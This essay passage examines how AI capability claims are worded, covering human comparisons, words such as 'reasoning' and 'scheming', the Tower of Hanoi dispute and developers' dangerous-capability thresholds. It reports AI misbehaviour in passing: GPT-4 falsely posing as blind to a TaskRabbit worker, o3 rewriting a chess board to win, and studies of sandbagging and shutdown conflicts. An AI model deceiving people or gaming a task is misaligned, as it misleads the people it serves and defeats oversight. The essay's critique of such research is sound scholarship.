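The new tests also included work that requires judgement, and people still did better at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though, and METR rated the best recent one, Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

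Other comparisons published that month make models look weaker still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with horizons based on figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

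Naam treats the gap as a refutation of the chart. It is evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of office work, which METR had warned against in January. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because real work is messier than those tasks, often depends on knowing the project, and rarely comes with an automatic check of the answer. In November 2026 a reporter could truthfully write that AI does a week of human work or that it falls short of an ordinary employee, but readers couldn't tell from the word "human" which people or which work either claim referred to.

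### Anthropocentric bias

Some philosophers think comparisons with people are often unfair to machines. Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds by an exaggerated picture of human performance. Buckner first criticized this in animal research, where scientists might demand that chimpanzees show a kind of insight people seldom show, and later extended the criticism to AI.

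Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024) distinguishes two mistakes. One is to assume that a model that fails a task lacks the underlying ability, when the prompt may have been clumsy or the model may have had too little room to write out the steps. The other is to dismiss a model's success because it reached the answer differently from a person.

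People readily excuse one another's failures. Rein and colleagues reported a second score for the GPQA experts that didn't count their clear slips as errors, and it was nine points higher. METR excluded failed human attempts partly because they often had irrelevant causes. But a model that makes a silly mistake on a task it usually solves gets a lower score.

Some of these objections have good answers. METR uses its human times to measure tasks, and the time someone spends before giving up because of a broken connection is a poor measure of the task. METR also makes allowances for models by adjusting the software around a model before the main test to remove spurious failures, and by restarting runs when its own systems break. A model's mistake matters to a user whether or not the model "really" has the ability, so an employer has no reason to forgive it.

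Comparisons can also be biased in the model's favor. Developers have a strong incentive to find the best prompt and tools for their model, and much less incentive to do the same for the people it is compared with. If contractors gave up because the bonus was too small, the model outscored people who weren't trying very hard. Treating their failure as a lack of ability is the first mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe, applied to humans. The best protection against both biases is to give people and models equally good conditions, or at least to report how the conditions differed.

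The charge of dismissing unfamiliar methods is harder to assess from scores. If two systems add numbers correctly by different methods, testers can't tell from the scores whether the difference matters. It will matter if one method stops working on longer numbers, and testers can check that without asking which method is more human.

### Why people want the comparison anyway

Some scales avoid all these difficulties by comparing models only with each other, but readers can't tell from a score of 1.3 whether a model could do their accounts. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) defends human time as a "common currency" that makes very different tasks comparable, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also admits that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI varies, since some simple spatial tasks are easy for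 people and hard for AI, and other tasks are the reverse.

Employers and regulators have a stronger reason to compare AI with people, who are usually the alternative to using it. A hospital considering AI to read scans needs to know whether the AI would miss more cancers than its radiologists do. A regulator who demanded perfection might block a system that makes fewer mistakes than radiologists, leaving patients worse off. Some developers also define danger thresholds by a model's ability to replace their own research staff, and applying such a threshold requires an estimate of what the staff can do.

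This supports specific comparisons but gives little support to using the label on its own. The hospital needs to know how the AI compares with its own radiologists, under their usual workload and with their usual equipment. A win over medical students or the best radiologist in the country would not help it decide. A claim that names the people and the conditions can be neutral between enthusiasts and critics, because both can check that the AI missed 12 cancers where these radiologists missed 15.

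"Expert-level" gives readers less information than that, and it also works partly as advice to trust the model, because an expert is someone whose answers other people have reason to rely on. Whether that is good advice depends on who else is available. Suppose a model diagnoses skin conditions better than family doctors but worse than dermatologists. In a city with many dermatologists, a patient who relies on the model instead of seeing one will get worse care, but in a village a day's travel from the nearest doctor, the same model may be the best adviser available.

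## "Reasoning", "understanding" and "deception"

"Expert-level" describes how good a model's answers are, while verbs such as "reasons", "understands" and "deceives" also suggest how the model produces them. Computer scientists worried about such words long before language models existed. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", which are names that programmers give to parts of a program after abilities they hope it has. Researchers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead themselves and many others. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding.

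In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) finds the same habit in modern AI. An IBM executive said that the company's Watson program could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and a DeepMind researcher described when the Go program AlphaGo "thought" it would win. Mitchell grants that engineers may use these verbs as shorthand, but suspects that this affects how they think about their own systems.

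McDermott's trick also works on capability reports. In a report that a model understood a contract, a reader can replace "understood" with "G0034ed" and see what information remains. There may be a good deal, such as correct answers to 18 of 20 questions about the contract, or none.

People who argue about a mental word are often arguing about different questions: whether it is true of the system, whether it predicts what the system will do, or what it leads readers to feel and do. The answers can differ for the same word. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, worked by simple rules, such as one that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" (Bender, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). It did not understand its users, and anyone who relied on the idea that it did would soon have made bad predictions. Yet users readily credited it with understanding, a tendency researchers now call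 the ELIZA effect. The sentence "The chess program wants to protect its queen" may be just as false, but it predicts the next few moves well and hardly stirs anyone's feelings.

### Should reports use mental words at all?

Developers usually call the intermediate text that reasoning models write "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to stop using such terms. Some of their best evidence comes from models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search program took to solve it, and the path. They then swapped the records, so that each maze came with the steps for a different maze. Models trained on the swapped records found paths as well as models trained on the correct ones, or better. Accuracy dipped only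 when the training data mixed correct and swapped records.

If the intermediate text were reasoning that led to the answer, reasoning about the wrong maze should have ruined the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the text, regardless of its meaning. They got a similar result when they trained existing language models to answer questions using incorrect intermediate steps. When they showed intermediate text to people who couldn't check the answers themselves, these people became more likely to accept wrong answers. They therefore consider "thinking" an unsupported and harmful description.

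This is strong evidence about the text but weaker evidence about the models. People's accounts of how they solved a problem are often wrong too, and we don't conclude that they solved it without reasoning. Neutral replacements are also hard to find. Kambhampati and colleagues propose "derivational trace", but that term suggests that the answer derives from the trace, which is what they doubt. They also call one well-known model's output "mumblings" and say that the model will "babble".

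The computer scientist Murray Shanahan would keep the mental words but take more care over what they refer to. In his view, asking a bare language model who first walked on the Moon amounts to asking which words are likely to follow that question in a text. A richer vocabulary may suit a larger system that contains the model, looks things up and corrects itself. Shanahan and two colleagues later compared a chatbot to an actor playing a role. On that view, the character can lie without the model wanting to deceive anyone, so a writer can use ordinary English without making claims about the machinery. The distinction is less helpful if the same character appears in nearly every conversation, because a customer who has lost money to its lies won't care much whether the model wanted to deceive them.

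The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should use mental words because they help us predict what a system will do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Dennett held we predict some systems best from the "intentional stance", by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires. To beat a chess program, for example, a player doesn't trace its circuits but assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, and works out its next move from that. But such predictions can work well on familiar cases and then fail suddenly. A person who gets the first hundred moves of a repetitive puzzle right will usually get the next hundred right, but a model may not.

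David Chalmers suggests adding the prefix "quasi-" to the words instead. A system has a "quasi-belief" that Paris is the capital of France if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really believes anything. An enthusiast and a sceptic can both accept this description, so it is neutral between them. But the prefix is ugly, and a journalist will probably delete it. The term is also not very informative, since the chess program has quasi-beliefs too.

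Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that we should take the words literally. They start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions. Answering a question, they argue, requires understanding it, and understanding involves beliefs and other mental states. They don't think it matters that a model only multiplies numbers, because a description of someone's neurons doesn't show that the person has no beliefs. They also point out that the impression of talking to someone soon disappeared with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more consistent chatbot might simply produce a stronger ELIZA effect. Someone who denies that a model understands questions can also reject Cappelen and Dever's starting point, and say that the model doesn't "answer"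 questions in the full sense but only produces text that we use as an answer.

Evaluators can't settle this, and a capability report seldom needs them to. They can test whether a word predicts well if they say what it is supposed to predict. The two disputes below went badly partly because people had not agreed on what the words were supposed to predict.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

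In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test language models. They chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator. They compared models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a reasoning mode, usually over 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles but did worse on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they began to write less intermediate text, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. One model made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong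 by about the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes eleven. The researchers concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, in a comment that the model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The comment makes three main objections:

- In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so Apple had marked models as failing at impossible puzzles.
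- Long solutions take a lot of text. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short.
- When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they were highly accurate, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. Apple's researchers dropped the larger sizes in a revised version, and pointed out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable size. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, each move takes about ten tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and most of the models could use 64,000. The models also typically made their first mistake with eight disks within the first 50 or so moves, long before they could have run out of tokens.

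Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side was partly right. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

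A collapse can also have a dull explanation. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It solves the puzzle only if every move is right, so its chance of success with *m* moves is 0.99^*m*:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model is equally good at every move, but on a chart the accumulated errors look like a sudden loss of ability. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a version of the puzzle with scrambled disk labels, which rules out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed again, and the results fitted a more refined model of small accumulating errors. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models Apple tested wrote less as the puzzles grew, or why they made mistakes so much sooner in River Crossing.

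This was partly a disagreement about the word "reasoning". The unsolvable puzzles were a plain mistake, and experiments could test whether long answers caused the failures. But Lawsen's program and Apple's list of moves support opposite conclusions mainly because the two sides mean different things by the word. If reasoning is finding a method, a correct program is evidence of it, although many textbooks contain that program and a model might just recall it. Apple's researchers gave a similar reason for not allowing tools, and compared themselves to a teacher who makes students do integrals by hand. Failure at eight disks is evidence against reasoning only if the word means carrying out a long procedure without a slip, a standard that many people who understand the puzzle would also fail.

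Both sides could have accepted a sentence like "these models rarely list all the moves correctly beyond about eight disks, but they can write a program that does". *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered *The Illusion of Thinking*, but they probably would not have covered a paper with that sentence as its title.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine kinds of puzzle and somewhat newer models, such as Kimi K2, and again reported limits as the puzzles grew. All the models named here date from 2025. Their scores are still accurate, but citing them as evidence of what "AI" can do in late 2026 repeats the mistake Bowman called underclaiming. A model that can run its own programs also doesn't need to list the moves.

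### Apes and scheming

Unlike "reasoning", which flatters a model, "scheming" implies wrongdoing. AI safety researchers use the word to mean covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute and want better evidence for scheming because they take the risk seriously.

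The ape studies began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee named Nim. He recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published the results, and funding for the field collapsed.

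Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often leave out control conditions, don't say in advance what would count as scheming, and describe their results in mental terms that the results don't support. Several of their examples are convincing:

- One study told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and they did. The study called this "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, but it may only show that models follow instructions.
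- Another found that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, and called this "evaluation awareness". An image classifier that can sort indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors.
- A study of models cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, when they may just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept the charge against OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

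They also suggest a test of how much of the alarm comes from the story. In many studies, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and sometimes follows the more worrying one. A researcher could build the same conflict around which dessert to recommend. If the model wavered just as often, that would suggest the alarm comes from the story, since nobody would consider inconsistent dessert recommendations a threat to humanity.

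A researcher who had worked on some of the criticised studies agreed with much of this, especially the need for controls, but defended the mental words, arguing that the papers would be much harder for ordinary readers to follow without them. Summerfield and colleagues had questioned such words by comparing models to actors, whose behaviour on stage reveals little about their own beliefs or desires. The researcher accepted the comparison but thought it supported using mental words. If a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, mental words are the right ones for the character, and the default assistant is the character that users nearly always meet. Another commentator added that nobody can define strategic deception without saying what the deceiver believes.

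That last point seems right, and Summerfield and colleagues come close to making it. They say that an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. The practical disagreement is then about evidence. A tester can collect some by asking the model the same question in many settings, including some where a false answer would help it reach its goal. If it answers falsely only in those settings, describing it as deceiving predicts its behaviour better than describing it as making mistakes. The reply doesn't defend the weaker studies, however, because a model playing a character scripted to give wrong answers isn't scheming.

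Summerfield and colleagues also consider whether catastrophic risks justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. They answer that scientists invite groupthink when they let the importance of an outcome affect how they assess evidence. But under Douglas's distinction, the size of a possible disaster can be a good reason for a developer to start monitoring a model before the evidence is conclusive, even though it is not evidence that the model is scheming.

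### One claim in three vocabularies

Summerfield and colleagues' best-known anecdote comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It posed as a blind person. Writers could describe the episode in at least three ways:

- **Mental:** GPT-4 tried to deceive a worker into solving a CAPTCHA by pretending to be blind.
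- **Behavioural:** In a test where a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, GPT-4 produced a message to a worker that falsely described the sender as blind.
- **Mechanical:** Given the text so far, GPT-4 computed probabilities for the next token, and software selected one and repeated the process until it had a message containing the word "blind" or something similar.

| Version | What it predicts | Whom it seems to blame | What it leaves out |
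|---|---|---|---|
| Mental | False statements wherever the truth would get in the way, and true ones elsewhere | The model | The researcher's part |
| Behavioural | Similar messages if someone repeats the test | The model and the researcher | Whether the falsehood served a goal |
| Mechanical | The exact odds of every message in principle, and almost nothing until someone runs the model | Nobody, or perhaps the company | The worker, and the fact that the message was false |

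The mental version predicts the most, so it needs the most evidence. Summerfield and colleagues note that the prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the researcher hinted at lying. The behavioural version is the safest given the public evidence. The mechanical version is no more cautious, because it omits the only thing that made the episode worth reporting.

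Some of what is misleading in the first version comes from omitting the researcher, not from the verb "deceive". "After a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the site for it, GPT-4 tried to deceive a worker" uses the same verb and gives a much fairer picture. A purely behavioural sentence could also omit the researcher.

### "Just predicts text" and "hallucinates"

Sceptics often say that a language model doesn't reason but "just predicts text". This sounds like an engineering description without wishful mnemonics.

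Bender offers a serious version of the claim as a rival hypothesis, in which a model represents how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning. Bender argues that benchmark scores can't establish "reasoning" without a theory of how the system produces its answers. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to the claim that a model does *not* reason, and anyone who makes that claim should say which tasks the model will fail as a result.

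The popular version makes no such prediction. It is as true of a weak model from 2019 as of the best current one, so it can't explain why the current model solves problems that the older one can't. A model could predict the last line of a difficult proof by working through the proof or by having seen it before, and the phrase covers both cases. It also isn't quite accurate for reasoning models. As Kambhampati and colleagues describe, developers train these further on problems with checkable answers and adjust them to make correct answers more likely, whether or not anyone would have written the same text.

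The word "just" also plays down what a model does, as "a mere" plays down the score in "a mere 78". *Against LLM Reductionism* objects to similar descriptions of what models can do, including "pattern matching" and the metaphor "stochastic parrots". "Outputs text one token at a time" is neutrally worded, while "reasons" suggests more ability and "just predicts text" suggests less. Both of these need evidence that the neutral phrase doesn't.

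Critics object to "hallucination" for a different reason, because a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, while a chatbot that invents a court case hasn't perceived anything. "Confabulation", a term for the false memories that some patients produce without meaning to deceive, fits better but still suggests an illness. "Fabrication" suggests intent. In 2024 three philosophers proposed "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of talk produced without concern for the truth, which may be accurate but is also an insult. None of these terms describes a single error better than "the model cited a case that does not exist". Evaluators who count such errors need a general term, but their choice of term matters less than their rule for counting. A lawyer who reads that a tool hallucinates on 17% of queries needs to know whether that figure includes answers that cite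 real cases for claims those cases don't support.

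## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Rules for counting matter most when the count decides what a company does next, as it does with a capability threshold. A threshold has the form "if a model can do X, take precautions Y", so someone who writes that a model "has crossed the threshold" is both describing the model and implying that precautions are due.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities combine description and evaluation, much as thick words such as "cruel" do. But companies write their own thresholds and can rewrite them, whereas nobody decided what "cruel" should mean.

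Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains some of the most detailed capability thresholds. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, lists each capability in a table beside the precautions Anthropic plans to take and the stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader who learns that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore infer less about what Anthropic will do than they could have in 2025.

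### Which words measure and which judge

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background, so testers know roughly whom to recruit. They can then give two groups of volunteers the same task, one with the model and one without. Suppose the group without it gets 20% of the steps right and the group with it gets 35%. The testers have measured the help, but whether a gain of 15 points is significant depends on how much extra danger someone is willing to accept.

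The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. To reach it, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Footnotes clarify several of these terms. The team might have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists number in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The comparison with COVID-19 is harder to apply, because no one can measure the damage from a weapon that hasn't been built, and Anthropic doesn't specify which of the pandemic's harms count. It killed millions of people and closed schools and businesses around the world.

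Another threshold covers automated research and development (R&D), for now mainly research on AI itself. Anthropic reaches it if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic can also reach it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires that the company observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

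"Double the rate of progress" is easy to misread. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and the efficiency of algorithms also grows 3-fold, for a combined scale-up of 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because growth compounds, that makes 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. If progress runs at *r* times the normal rate, the yearly scale-up is

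scale-up = 9^*r*

An 18-fold scale-up corresponds to an *r* of only about 1.3, so a reader who took "double" to mean 18-fold would announce much too early that the threshold had been reached.

| Anthropic's term | What evaluators can measure | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Significantly help" | How much better people do with the model | How much better is significant |
| "Basic technical backgrounds" | The volunteers' degrees and experience | Whether they resemble likely attackers |
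| Harm comparable to COVID-19 | Deaths and costs in the pandemic | Which losses count, and what a new weapon might do |
| Replacing all research staff | Which tasks the model completes | Which parts of the job matter |
| "Within a factor of 5" | Both costs | Nothing, once Anthropic has chosen the 5 |
| "Double the rate of progress" | Scores of successive models | Which scores stand for progress |
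| "Substantially attributable" to automation | How much staff use AI, and for what | What would have happened without it |

Choosing a number also requires a judgement, since someone at Anthropic preferred 5 to 2 or 10. But people who think 5 is absurd can still agree with those who support it on whether a model's costs fall within it, so the finding is neutral between the two sides. They can't agree in the same way on whether a model meets a threshold of "significantly" until someone turns that word into a number.

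### Three revisions in 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, worded the acceleration threshold differently, requiring AI to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers queried the wording, Anthropic (2026) explained that the phrase could mean either doubling the rate at which AI's capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

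Anthropic's example of 3-fold growth from computing and 3-fold from algorithms can illustrate how much these readings differ. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, so they make two years of algorithmic progress in one, while computing power grows as usual. The scale-up is 3 × 9 = 27-fold, and *r* is 1.5. If the threshold concerns productivity, the company has crossed it, but if it concerns capabilities, the company is only halfway from normal progress to the threshold.

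Anthropic wrote on its web page that neither of the April updates significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the change log, however, it described the new definition as involving "some substantive changes" to reflect what it had meant all along.

In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold is easier to reach in that damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but harder in that the model must replace a scarce specialist instead of giving significant help. Whether it is easier or harder to reach overall depends on the model. One that significantly helps an expert team make a weapon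 much worse than COVID-19, without replacing any specialist, might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

In July's version 3.4, Anthropic settled whether AI that only prevents a slowdown counts toward the R&D threshold, a question that had come up in staff discussions. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual rate. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but progress has not sped up. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

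These fixes are sensible, and the change log contains no evidence that Anthropic chose its wording to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold. But the people who approve the revisions also know how the company's latest models are performing. If Anthropic says in January that a model is below a threshold and in July that its successor is too, the two claims may also refer to different thresholds with the same name.

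### Other companies' wording

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have put their thresholds in other places. The table compares Anthropic's current wording with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, in paraphrase:

| Developer | Help with weapons | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Double the rate of progress |
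| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lower level: like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer. Higher level: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

If an AI tripled a laboratory's rate of progress, it would cross Anthropic's threshold and almost certainly Google's, but not OpenAI's higher level. The laboratory's staff could describe the same facts as "crossed" or "not crossed", depending on which company's framework they used.

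For weapons, "meaningful" is as open to interpretation as "significant". OpenAI's choice of 2021 also affects the answer, because a current model looks more helpful when the tools a novice would otherwise use are older. Google's version depends on expected harm, so it is a threshold for risk more than for capability. To apply it, evaluators need to estimate how many people would try to use such a weapon, which they can't learn by testing the model.

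### Claude Opus 4 and rule-out tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included automatic filters for dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic added them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the company's weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so.

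That was enough under the policy of the time. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required its staff to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so remaining doubt counted in favour of safeguards. In terms of the earlier rule for weighing errors, the policy treated a false reassurance as much worse than a false alarm.

Developers usually make that affirmative case with rule-out tests. Failing such a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing is only weak evidence that the model has it. For example, a model that fails a quiz on basic virology could hardly guide a novice through laboratory work, but many students who would pass the quiz couldn't either.

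Say the developer starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that its model could guide a novice. A model with that ability would pass the quiz 99% of the time, and one without it would still pass 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 12%. The developer has lost its proof of safety without gaining much evidence of danger. (A failure is also only reassuring if the model was trying.)

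"We can't rule it out" is therefore partly a statement about the tests. Another developer with a harder test that the same model failed could have ruled the capability out and released the model without the safeguards. Anthropic's wording about Opus 4 was honest in this respect, since it described the company's uncertainty and didn't present it as a discovery about the model. Because the policy called for action under uncertainty, Anthropic could take the precaution without claiming to know that the model was dangerous.

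Anthropic also changed the instruction that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat comes mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but "protected to the ASL-3 standard" meant protection against fewer kinds of attacker at the end of May than at the beginning.

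### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer show that a model was below a capability threshold. In February the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

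METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the main assessment, a survey of 16 members of staff. The crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its Risk Report then stated: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

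METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate wording, stating that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

The same survey supports at least three sentences:

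- No participant believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold (Anthropic).
- Fifteen of 16 put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not directly answer (METR).
- Nearly a third of the participants did not at first call it unlikely (a critic, perhaps).

METR's sentence is the best of these because it includes the 50% threshold, which is the weakest point in the evidence. If all the participants had thought the chance was 45%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was 1%. Treating "below 50%" as "doesn't believe it" makes sense only if a false reassurance is no worse than a false alarm. For anyone who considers a false reassurance 99 times worse, the limit is 1%, and no answers to this survey could have ruled out the capability. So the survey's designers settled part of the question of acceptable risk when they wrote the answer boxes, perhaps without noticing.

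Following up only with people who gave alarming answers creates a different problem, because it can only make the overall result more reassuring. If three people misread the question and gave answers that were too alarming, and three others misread it and gave answers that were too reassuring, Anthropic would correct only the first three mistakes. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

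METR also objected to the wording of the survey. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, and its introduction told staff that their answers were a main input for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR asked for more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. These were in effect requests for neutrality, because Anthropic wanted to find out what its staff thought and the questions may have nudged them.

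Even a perfect survey could have missed an enormous speed-up in progress. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. Participants could still truthfully say that no model had fully replaced a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The conclusion was probably true, but the published reasons did not support it.

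### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of a breakpoint

Anthropic repeated the exercise in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. One of 18 staff members thought the model could already fully replace an entry-level researcher. By then the policy included the new threshold for acceleration, so Anthropic also had to estimate whether progress had doubled.

It compared how fast its models' scores had risen recently with how fast they had risen before. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the recent period began. For example, suppose a company's score on an index rises by 4, 4, 4, 4, 6 and 12 points in six successive quarters. If the recent period starts after the third quarter, the average quarterly gain rises from 4 to 7.3 points, an increase of 1.8 times. If it starts after the fourth quarter, the ratio is 2.25, and after the fifth it is 2.7.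 The threshold is 2, so whether the company crosses it depends on where the recent period starts.

Statisticians can choose a breakpoint without considering the consequences by picking the one that fits the data best. But when several fit about equally well and give different estimates, statisticians can't say whether the pace of progress has doubled until someone decides how to handle the disagreement. Someone who worries most about missing an acceleration will take the highest estimate seriously.

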